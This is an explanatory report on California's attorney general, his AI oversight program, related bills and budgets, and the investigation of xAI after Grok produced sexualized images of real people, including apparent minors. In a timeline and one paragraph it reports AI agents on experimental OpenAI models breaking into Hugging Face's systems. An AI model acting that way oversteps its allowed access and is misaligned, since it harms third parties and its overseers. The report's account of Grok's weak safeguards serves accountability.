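# California's attorney general, the AI oversight program and the xAI investigation over Grok images

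## The interview, the attorney general's office and its legal powers

On 17 February 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that his office was building a program to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) and continuing its investigation of Elon Musk's company xAI. The investigation concerns xAI's chatbot, Grok, which people had used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Such images, whether real or fabricated, are called non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Some of the Grok images appeared to show children, and sexual imagery of anyone under 18 is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

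### What Bonta said

Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) is a short news report on the interview and paraphrases most of Bonta's remarks. Bonta said the office was "beefing up" its in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". A bill then before the state legislature would have required the office to set up a similar program.

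Bonta's office had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January. A month later, it was in discussions with the company and still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. Bonta said xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. He also said that stopping now would not earn the company "a pass" for what it had already done.

xAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. In January it had said that Grok would now reject requests for sexualized images of real people, such as edits that put them in a bikini, and that it blocked such images in places where they are illegal. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other. Bonta was talking about "some" sexualized content, and the Reuters report leaves open whether he meant pictures of real people or of invented ones.

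Bonta also called it unacceptable for AI chatbots to have sexually explicit conversations with young people or to tell them how to kill themselves. The report paraphrases this remark in a single sentence that names no company and includes no legal claim. He said state authorities had told OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, of California's "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products. His office had helped oversee OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before.

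Bonta also warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI, citing its gridlock on data protection and AI. Parts of the industry and some Republican lawmakers want states to defer to federal authorities on the subject. In the same interview, Connecticut attorney general William Tong compared the harm from AI and social media to the opioid crisis.

xAI has changed both its owner and its name since the scandal began. Musk founded it in March 2023 and two years later combined it with X Corp., which runs the social network X. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, two weeks before the interview. The business became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in October, after President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Court papers from late 2026 therefore carry unfamiliar names: in The Record's *State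 AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the defendants are SpaceX, X and "SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI)".

### The office and its reach

A state attorney general is the state's lawyer and, in consumer matters, its main civil prosecutor. The position is separate from the US attorney general, who serves the president. California voters elect their attorney general every four years, on the same cycle as the governor. According to *SB 69* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state constitution makes the attorney general California's chief law officer, with a duty to see that state laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced". The attorney general also heads the California Department of Justice, a role that gives the office much of its investigative power.

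Bonta, a Democrat, became attorney general in 2021, was first elected in 2022 and won re-election on 3 November 2026. According to the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026), the Associated Press called the race that night, when a partial count gave him 63.6% against 36.4% for the Republican Michael Gates. Gates is an Orange County city administrator who served briefly in the US Department of Justice under Trump (Law360, *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*). The final figures may differ slightly, since the secretary of state has until 11 December to certify them. Bonta's re-election means he stays in charge of the xAI investigation, which he opened.

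California's attorney general has more influence over AI than most other state attorneys general because of where AI companies are based. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* described California as "home to many of the companies at the forefront of AI research and development". If a California court orders a San Francisco company to change how it tests its models, the product changes for users everywhere. xAI has a looser tie to the state, since its headquarters are in Austin, Texas, and its California presence is an office in Palo Alto. California can still apply its laws to business that an outside company does in the state, but other states can do the same, and Virginia and Oregon went to court first over the Grok images.

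### From inquiry to judgment

An enforcement case tends to move through five stages: an inquiry, a cease-and-desist letter, an investigative subpoena, a lawsuit, and a settlement or judgment. The attorney general does not have to go through all of them. The office can sue without sending a letter, and many inquiries end without a lawsuit.

*Government Code section 11180*, unchanged since 1945 according to Public.Law's text, gives the head of any state department broad power to investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that this covers the attorney general as head of the Department of Justice. Bonta did not need a court's permission to open the xAI investigation, which he announced in the week of 12 January 2026.

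Bonta then sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, giving the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the images. A cease-and-desist letter is a written demand to stop conduct that the sender considers illegal. It is not a court order and carries no penalty of its own, but the recipient can no longer claim it was unaware of the objection and must either answer or be seen to ignore it.

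*Opinion No. 09-902* (Harris and Nolan, 2011), issued when Kamala Harris was attorney general, explains that the office can use investigative subpoenas to demand documents and testimony before any case exists, whereas private parties generally have to file a lawsuit before they can compel evidence from an opponent. If the recipient refuses, a judge can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt of court. Under *Government Code section 11181*, as published by Public.Law, the office can also demand answers to written questions and share what it learns with prosecutors in other states who are investigating the same conduct, provided they keep it confidential to the extent the law requires. California could therefore pass evidence about Grok to Virginia or Oregon.

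The OpenAI case shows how fast the later stages can go. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026, after AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. His office alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The office pleads its facts "on information and belief", the standard phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has yet to prove.

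The public record of the xAI investigation ends at a much earlier stage. The Reuters report mentions a letter and continuing discussions but no subpoena, and as of 23 November 2026 no lawsuit, settlement or closing of the investigation had become public. Investigations can continue privately for a long time, so the lack of news does not show that Bonta has dropped the matter.

A lawsuit that isn't dismissed on early motions usually ends in a settlement, and otherwise in a judgment after trial. The parties often ask a judge to enter the settlement as a judgment, which makes its terms enforceable as a court order.

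### The Unfair Competition Law

The xAI letter and the OpenAI lawsuit are both based on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 and following of the Business and Professions Code. Despite its name, it is mainly a consumer protection law. It defines unfair competition as "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and also includes misleading advertising. Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, a law firm treatise, notes that courts read the three adjectives, known as prongs, as alternatives, so a practice that fits any one of them breaks the law.

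Under the UCL's unlawful prong, a business practice that violates another law is also unfair competition, and the attorney general can sue over it even if the other law is a criminal one. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in a case about Lucky, a grocery chain accused of violating the Penal Code's ban on selling cigarettes to minors. The court held that alleging Lucky had violated the ban in its retail business was enough to allege unfair competition.

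The letter to xAI has the same structure. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), the conduct violates a Civil Code section on sexually explicit digital depictions of people who did not consent, the Penal Code's provisions on CSAM and on intimate images, and section 17200. Section 17200 adds no new prohibition, but it lets the attorney general pursue violations of the other laws in a civil case, where the state has to show only that its claims are more likely than not to be true, rather than prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. If xAI did not break those laws, for instance because a court held that the user and not the company created the image, a claim under this prong of section 17200 would fail.

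The fraudulent prong covers practices likely to deceive the public. It is easier to prove than ordinary fraud because the state does not have to show that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer relied on what it said. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people about how closely it monitored its experiments is of this type.

"Unfair" is the vaguest of the three. The statute does not define it, and California courts have used competing tests in consumer cases. Some courts weigh the harm to consumers against the business's reasons for the practice, while others ask whether the practice goes against a policy already written into law. With a new technology, the term can therefore cover conduct that no legislature foresaw, but neither the state nor the company can be sure in advance how a judge will rule.

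Private plaintiffs can use the UCL too, but only if they have lost money or property, and they cannot collect penalties. The attorney general faces neither restriction. This matters for the Grok images, since most of the people in them never paid xAI anything.

*Business and Professions Code § 17206*, as published by Counsel Stack, sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations, and judges decide case by case whether to count images, users, days or misleading statements. Ten thousand violations would bring penalties of at most $25 million, one ten-thousandth of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI when it bought the company. A million violations would bring up to $2.5 billion. In a case about mass-produced images, the counting method could matter as much as liability.

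The other main remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop or change a practice. Justia's text of *Business and Professions Code Section 17203* (2023) allows one against anybody who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and the penalty section uses the same words. The law therefore covers past conduct as well as present, which firmly supports Bonta's remark that stopping does not excuse a company. Anyone who intentionally violates such an injunction owes up to $6,000 per violation, according to Counsel Stack's text of *Business and Professions Code § 17207*, and each day of continuing conduct counts as a separate violation.

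A court can also order restitution, which returns money to the people a company took it from. Harris and Nolan's 2011 opinion treated injunctions, restitution and civil penalties as the only remedies. California has since added disgorgement, the surrender of profits from the illegal practice, in cases that the attorney general brings (FindLaw reproduces the provision). Disgorgement is more useful than restitution for the Grok images because it would take away what xAI earned from the tool, while restitution would go to subscribers who paid for it.

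Bonta is asking for all of these against OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with restitution, profits and binding orders. The suit also alleges public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, which a court can order the responsible party to abate.

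### Timeline, December 2025 to December 2026

- December 2025: Grok users begin making sexualized images of real women and children in large numbers.
- Week of 12 January 2026: Bonta announces an investigation of xAI.
- 16 January: Bonta sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter.
- 2 February: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- 17 February: Bonta and Tong speak to Reuters.
- 13 June: Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reports that several states have subpoenaed OpenAI.
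- July: Agents running on experimental OpenAI models attack Hugging Face.
- September: Bonta announces a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack.
- 30 September: Bonta serves an investigative subpoena on OpenAI.
- October: xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence.
- 3 November: Bonta wins re-election.
- 16 November: Bonta sues OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.
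- 23 November: Virginia and Oregon sue SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence over the Grok images.
- 1 December: A technology blog, in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), reports that New Mexico has sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX.

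## The AI oversight program and the bill that would have required it

Very little is public about Bonta's AI oversight program beyond its name and its stated purpose, which is to build in-house expertise. The Reuters article on his February interview gives no staff numbers, budget, director or start date. Bonta's office appears to have published none of these details in the nine months since, nor any report on the program's work.

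Bonta planned to hire technical staff before the interview. In November 2025, four lawyers at the firm Jenner & Block told clients in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) that he had recently announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Investigative technologists are usually technical specialists who work on cases alongside lawyers, testing products and working out which company records to demand. Cease and colleagues expected the new staff to help enforce the AI laws that California had just passed. It is unknown whether Bonta filled the posts. The program he described three months later may consist of those few hires or be something larger.

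### Claims that it is a separate enforcement unit

Several blogs have described the program in much firmer terms. Ho (2026), in a post the day after the interview, called it "an enforcement unit with investigators, legal staff, and subpoena power". The headline of the Reuters article uses the word "unit", but the text doesn't mention investigators, a permanent staff or new powers. The remark about subpoenas is misleading because the attorney general's office already had that power, and Bonta could have subpoenaed xAI without the program. Starting a program also can't give him new powers, which have to come from the legislature.

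Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 5 March, lists the sections of the California Department of Justice, and none is for AI. The Public Rights Division has twelve sections, including Antitrust, Consumer Protection, Civil Rights Enforcement and Corporate Fraud, and the Criminal Law Division has one for cybercrime. The list is some evidence that the program was not a separate part of the office, but the hearing took place only 16 days after the interview, so Bonta may have created a section later.

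The office's consumer protection lawyers already work on AI. A job notice on the website of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) lists AI among their subjects, along with online safety and privacy. The program most likely adds expertise to existing sections rather than creating a new bureau, though the evidence for this is thin.

### What Senate Bill 69 would have required

Senate Bill 69 (SB 69) would have made a program of this kind a legal duty. Its author was Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Pleasanton, east of San Francisco. The text, published as California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence program* (2025), is a single new section of the Government Code. It would have required the attorney general to build "internal expertise in artificial intelligence", including its uses, its risks and its effects on civil rights. The program had to include:

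- a designated team or office in the Department of Justice for legal and policy questions about AI
- legal and technical staff, either new recruits or existing employees with new training, who know AI, machine learning and automated decision systems (software that makes or guides decisions about people, for example in hiring)
- work with universities, civil rights organizations and technical experts
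- work with other state agencies, including the Department of Technology and the Government Operations Agency

The bill would also have required the attorney general to send the legislature a public report by 1 July 2027 and every year after that. Each report would have covered the department's work under the law, important developments in AI law and policy, and recommendations for further safeguards.

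SB 69 dealt only with what the attorney general's staff should know and how they should organize themselves. It contained no new prohibition, penalty or investigative power. The attorney general might have satisfied the requirement for a "team or office" by designating a few people in an existing section.

### The votes

The Senate passed SB 69 by 35 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025). At the time, the bill was about Clean Cars 4 All, a state program that helps low-income residents replace polluting cars, and it would have let local air districts claim their money faster. On 23 June, when the bill was in the Assembly, McNerney replaced its whole text with the AI program. Californians call this maneuver "gut and amend", and the state's air regulator used the phrase in its record of the bill, CARB's *Senate Bill 69 (McNerney), Artificial Intelligence Program*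 (2025).

So the Senate never voted on the AI program. This is easy to miss because the Assembly's analysis prints the 35–0 result directly above the new AI title.

Two Assembly committees approved the AI text: the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection by 14–0 on 8 July, and the Judiciary Committee by 12–0 a week later. The Judiciary Committee also recommended the bill for the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial bills that a chamber can pass without debate.

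Nobody had registered opposition by the first of those hearings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) lists three supporters: the California Electric Transportation Coalition, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Transparency Coalition.ai, which wrote in favor of the AI program. The electric transportation group, at least, was probably left over from the clean-cars version of the bill. The Consumer Federation of America added its support three days after the hearing, in its *SB 69 Letter of Support* (2025).

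### The cost estimate and the end of the bill

The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), the Department of Justice expected to spend $3.8 million in the first fiscal year and $7 million each year after that. The money would have paid for 28 positions in the department's public rights, criminal law, general counsel and operations divisions, and for outside consultants to advise and train the staff. The department reported that it could not carry out the bill without new money, and the bill provided none.

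This was small for a department with a $1.3 billion budget and about 6,100 positions, roughly half of one percent of each. But the cost was permanent and would have come from the General Fund, the state's main pool of tax revenue.

On 20 August the committee moved SB 69 to its suspense file, where it keeps costly bills until it decides on them together. On 29 August it held the bill, so the full Assembly would not vote on it. No reason appears in the legislative record. Cost is the obvious explanation, since it was the only problem anyone had raised in writing, but committees also hold bills for political reasons they don't explain.

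Reuters wrote in February 2026 that the legislature "is considering" a bill to require the attorney general's office to establish a program to build AI expertise. Reuters almost certainly meant SB 69, whose text closely matches that description. California's legislature works in two-year sessions, so a 2025 bill could still be formally pending in early 2026. McNerney's other AI bill at the time, SB 813, doesn't fit because by January it proposed a new state commission.

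The bill also seems to have had no successor. *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, summarizes the eleven of his bills that became law that year, and none creates an AI program for the attorney general.

The word "considering" was therefore technically defensible but rather generous. The committee had held SB 69 almost six months before the interview, and LegiScan records no later action. CARB lists the bill as dead. The two-year session has since ended, so reviving the idea would require a new bill.

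Bonta did not need SB 69 to start his program. An attorney general can hire and train people within the existing budget, and he seems to have done that. Because the bill failed, Bonta or a successor can shrink or end the program without anyone's approval, and neither has to report on it. SB 69 would have required the first public report by July 2027, and that report would probably have answered the basic questions about the program.

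### AI positions in the 2026–27 budget

California's fiscal year starts on 1 July, and the governor proposes a budget in January. Two legislative agendas from spring 2026 go through Governor Gavin Newsom's budget proposals for the Department of Justice. Neither lists a request for an AI oversight program, though they do list requests for staff to enforce particular AI laws.

The largest is for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Cease and colleagues. The California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) for a 13 April budget hearing lists a request for eight permanent positions and $2.2 million. The new staff would review whistleblower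 complaints, report on those complaints to the legislature every year and enforce the rest of the act. That report is separate from the one in SB 69 and much narrower.

Newsom also proposed four permanent positions and $1.2 million for AB 853, a 2025 law on disclosing when AI has created or altered images, video or audio. In justifying the request, the department said it "currently lacks the legal and technical resources necessary" to evaluate AI disclosures, detect violations and investigate deceptive AI practices on the scale the law requires. This is the clearest public evidence of why Bonta wanted more expertise. The agenda is from April, two months after Bonta said he was building up the office, but the department may have written the sentence earlier, since the request dates from the January budget.

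Together the two requests come to 12 positions and $3.4 million, a little under half of what the department wanted for SB 69. The year before, California's *2025-26 Governor's Budget* proposed 1.5 positions and $469,000 for a law against election deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images that seem to show real people. The office's AI work is clearly growing, but the growth comes from individual laws.

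For comparison, the department requested $4.1 million in May for 16 temporary positions in its antitrust section, which investigates monopolies and price-fixing, according to MLex's *Calif. DOJ requests $4.1m for 16 antitrust limited-term positions in 2026-27* (2026). The number would rise to 34 positions the next year, at a cost of $8.6 million, before falling to 23 by 2029–30. The department made the request because federal antitrust enforcement had weakened, according to MLex's *Calif. DOJ wants to add 16 limited-term positions to antitrust staff*. By 19 June the department was advertising for temporary antitrust lawyers, according to the California Department of Justice's *Current DAG Vacancies* (2026).

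| Purpose | Positions | Cost in 2026–27 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI program under SB 69 (estimate for a failed bill) | 28 | $7.0 million | Permanent |
| Enforcing SB 53, on advanced AI models | 8 | $2.2 million | Permanent |
| Enforcing AB 853, on AI-made content | 4 | $1.2 million | Permanent |
| Antitrust cases | 16, rising to 34 | $4.1 million | Temporary |

When the office wanted a large antitrust team, it published a request with yearly staffing figures and a reason. Nothing similar has appeared for the AI program. Bonta may be paying for the program out of existing funds, he may regard the SB 53 and AB 853 positions as part of it, or the program may still be very small. Any of these would explain the missing budget line.

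All these figures are requests. Legislative staff recommended that both subcommittees hold the AI items open, which postponed a decision. It is unclear how many of the positions the final budget included.

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, found that the proposed budget would give the department 11 fewer positions overall than the year before.

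The money for AB 853 would come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which collects penalties from consumer protection cases and pays for new ones. The state had lent $280 million from this fund to the General Fund over two years. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review projected that the fund's balance would drop from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27. That would leave little for a bigger AI team until the fund is refilled. The state expects to repay the loans around 2027–28, and penalties from a successful case against an AI company could also help.

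### Staff experts or consultants

The main argument for in-house expertise is that lawyers can't investigate a system they don't understand. The Consumer Federation of America said enforcement agencies first have to know how AI systems work, what evidence to collect and how to prove discrimination. It also cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, which had found that technologists strengthened its investigations and helped it analyze algorithms for harm. The bureau was judging its own staff, so its finding is only modest evidence.

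The xAI investigation shows the need fairly well. Bonta wanted confirmation that Grok had stopped producing the images, which xAI's word alone can't provide. Someone has to test the chatbot with many different requests, from both free and paid accounts, and repeat the tests when xAI changes the model. Someone also has to know what records the company keeps, or investigators may subpoena the wrong ones.

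The attorney general's workload was also growing. In its analysis of SB 69, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed pending bills on price-fixing software, automated decisions, companion chatbots, AI labels and election deception. Many of them would have given the attorney general new laws to enforce. In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Newsom published recommendations on AI policy. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations noted that most of the recommendations concerned AI companies rather than expertise inside government.

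The objections are about money and duplication. In the April agenda, the Legislative Analyst's Office warned in its comments on firearms enforcement that the state's deficits "leave no capacity for new ongoing commitments". The 28 permanent positions for AI would also have been a new ongoing commitment.

Another concern is that the program would overlap with other teams. The office already has consumer protection lawyers who handle AI and a section for cybercrime, and it had requested a separate team for SB 53. The governor proposed two more positions for SB 53 at the Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports of safety incidents. But if four or five groups of lawyers all need technical help, one shared team of technologists makes more sense than several small ones.

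The office could also hire consultants when a case needs them, and the budget papers give a rough idea of the cost. For a law on social media warning labels, the department expected to pay computer science experts $500 to $1,000 an hour, or about $150,000 a year. It planned to spend $250,000 on consultants for SB 53.

Under SB 69, each position would have cost an average of $250,000 a year, including a share of training and outside advice. At the consultants' rates, that would pay for 250 to 500 hours, or about six to twelve weeks of full-time work. A consultant therefore costs less than an employee for one short investigation, but more if the office needs technical help for much of the year. This comparison is rough because many of the 28 positions would have gone to lawyers and administrators, and an in-house technologist might cost more or less than the average.

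By the end of 2026 the office had an open investigation of xAI, a lawsuit against OpenAI and several new AI laws to enforce. That looks like steady work for at least a handful of technologists. The public evidence for all 28 positions is weaker, since the Appropriations analysis doesn't explain how the department arrived at the number. Staff experts also wouldn't replace consultants entirely. The SB 69 estimate included both, and the office would still want independent witnesses at trial.

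The complaint against OpenAI shows that the office can already build a technically detailed case, but not whether employees or consultants did the technical work.

Misleading job titles can make it hard to compare California with other states. In July 2026, the New York State Office of the Attorney General began recruiting for a post it called *Director, Enterprise Artificial Intelligence*. "Enterprise" AI usually means tools that an organization uses itself, so the director may manage the office's own software and have no role in investigating AI companies.

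### SB 813 and outside assessors

McNerney had more success with SB 813, which relies on private assessors instead of the attorney general's staff. The Assembly passed it 67–6 on 30 August 2026 and Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and selection criteria. An applicant will have to document its qualifications and describe the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must also consider whether the organization's staff have enough technical skill and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The organization may charge those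 companies market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law's final text.

Once designated, an assessor must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. It can black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an assessor, and must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity when writing them.

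The law expressly does not require AI developers to hire an assessor or undergo an audit before offering a system in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. It sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

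The final version of SB 813 gives no role to the attorney general, who was central to the original plan. Under the 2025 version preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have chosen private organizations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. The attorney general would also have written the rules for the organizations' safety plans and conflicts of interest. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

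In January 2026, McNerney moved the job to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Later amendments dropped the commission, left the work with the Government Operations Agency, and removed the presumption in favor of developers.

SB 813 could still affect the attorney general's cases. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may now treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that Bonta sues could present such an audit in its defense, and his office would then need someone who can judge whether the tests were sound.

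## How Grok came to produce sexualized images of real people

In December 2025, anyone on X could use Grok to alter a photo someone else had posted. The user replied to the photo, tagged the @Grok account and typed what to change. Within seconds, the account posted the edited picture in the same thread, where the person in it and anyone else reading could see it.

Around Christmas, X added a second route, an "Edit image" button on pictures across the site. Musk promoted it on 25 December with a video of a user adding two children to a photo of a couple. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), the button was on by default, people could not opt out, and X did not notify them when someone edited their pictures. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the edited images appeared as replies.

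Grok also has its own app and website, where users can upload photos, edit them privately and turn them into short videos. *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp*, a consumer protection complaint filed in March 2026, cites a WIRED investigation that found "vastly more explicit" material there than on X.

Most people who tagged Grok did so in replies to other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. The 97.5% includes ordinary questions as well as image requests, so it is only a rough guide to how often users edited strangers' photos.

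### The difference from "nudify" apps

Apps and websites that digitally undress people existed long before Grok produced such images. Their users have to find the tool, upload a photo and share the result somewhere else. Some people instead ask others on forums to make the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan board where some users request sexual fakes and others make them. Grok users needed no separate tool or helper, and Grok published the result to an existing audience.

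*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), estimates that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because videos take more work than still images, but the gap is very large. The article quotes Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, as saying that earlier tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had.

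Bouchaud found recognizable public figures in only 6% of Grok's images and concluded that the rest probably showed regular users or minor influencers.

### Spicy mode, the December rollout and the system prompt

xAI had sold Grok as a less restricted chatbot from the beginning. Its early marketing promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", a line that Virginia quotes in its lawsuit, according to the Associated Press report in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

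Users were already publicly using Grok to undress women in images by May 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery, cites a report on the practice that the technology site 404 Media published that month. The practice began at least seven months before the scandal, and xAI could have read about it in the press.

On 4 August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexually explicit content. Adult content is legal, and a company can allow it while banning sexual images of real people, but the two are harder to separate when a model can make both. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't draw a hard line faces a more complex problem with more gray areas.

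The official complaints give different dates for when the image tools reached all users. Baltimore says xAI made them free to everyone around 7 August 2025, and that sexual images "exploded" after the company released its Grok 4.1 model in mid-November. Virginia says image generation and editing reached all users in December. The two may be describing different products, since the August date fits Grok Imagine and the December date fits the new button on X.

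On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. Musk's posts probably drew people to the feature, but the button was less than a week old and the trend had already started, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the increase he caused.

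The most debated of xAI's choices is the system prompt, the written instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user types anything. According to Virginia, xAI's published prompt materials contained few restrictions on sexual content, an instruction to "assume good intent", and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage.

*Safety Instructions* (pre63, 2025), an unofficial copy of the prompt from early December 2025 that a user posted on a code-sharing site, contains the same phrase. It also bans help with creating CSAM, including fictional depictions, so the instructions on minors were less permissive than the Virginia excerpt suggests. Its list of banned activities covers hacking, drugs and weapons but doesn't mention sexual images of real adults. If the copy is accurate, the prompt did not specifically prohibit the most common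 type of image in the scandal.

xAI's general safety policy had a similar gap. The company's most basic safeguard, according to xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), was to train and instruct its models to decline requests that show "clear intent" to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others. A request to change someone's clothes in a photo may show no such intent, even when the person would never have agreed.

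The prompt is only partial evidence of how Grok worked. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) warn in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* against confusing a system's written instructions with its performance. A model can fail to follow a strict prompt, and separate filters can block images that a lax prompt would allow. The images on X are much stronger evidence than the prompt that Grok's safeguards failed.

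### The safeguards other developers use

Developers can limit sexual images at several points. They can remove sexual material from the training data, which makes the model worse at producing it, and then train the model to refuse certain requests. After release, a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) can check each request before the model acts on it, and another can check the finished image before anyone sees it. Many developers also ban sexual edits of real people outright. This rule is easier to apply to edits than to images made from text alone, because the user has supplied a photo and the system can assume that the person in it is real.

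ChatGPT refused to put real people in sexualized clothing when Bloomberg tested it in January. CIR, a research organization that investigates online abuse, adds in its analysis *Grok'd* that ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before making an image and that Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. CIR says people have abused both "far less visibly" than Grok. But neither tool posts its images on a social network where researchers can count them, so the abuse could be less visible without being less common.

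Virginia argues that most major developers designed their products to prevent such images and that xAI "declined to implement these safeguards". More than half of the requests CIR collected used repeated wording whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone, and CIR concluded that X could have easily detected and blocked them. AI Forensics found in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that users didn't need any tricks, since Grok made the images in response to simple, direct requests.

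Grok typically refused to make nude images but would put people in revealing clothes, according to the newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. That would explain why bikinis, often transparent ones, were so common. Whoever set this limit apparently based it on how much skin an image showed, with little regard for whether the person pictured had agreed to it.

Pfefferkorn told PBS that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems and that effective safeguards are hard to build because users keep finding ways around them. That is a fair point about determined users, but it doesn't explain why simple requests worked. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, after xAI restricted the feature. Limiting the tool to paying users may have caused part of the drop, but the drop still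 suggests that xAI could have prevented many of the images by acting earlier.

### How many images there were

Researchers and journalists have tried to count the images, with results ranging from thousands an hour to three million in 11 days. All the counts in the table cover images the @Grok account posted publicly on X. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, did her count for Bloomberg, whose article appears in The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the CCDH's definition and method.

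| Count | Period | Sample | What counted | Share | Apparent minors | Extrapolated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | 2% looked 18 or younger, in any clothing | None |
| Oh (The Star) | 24 hours, 5–6 Jan | Images posted by @Grok | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | 85% of Grok's images overall | Not given | None (about 6,700 an hour) |
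| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 31 Dec–8 Jan | 525,000 images from 1–7 Jan | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | Not given | 1.8 million |
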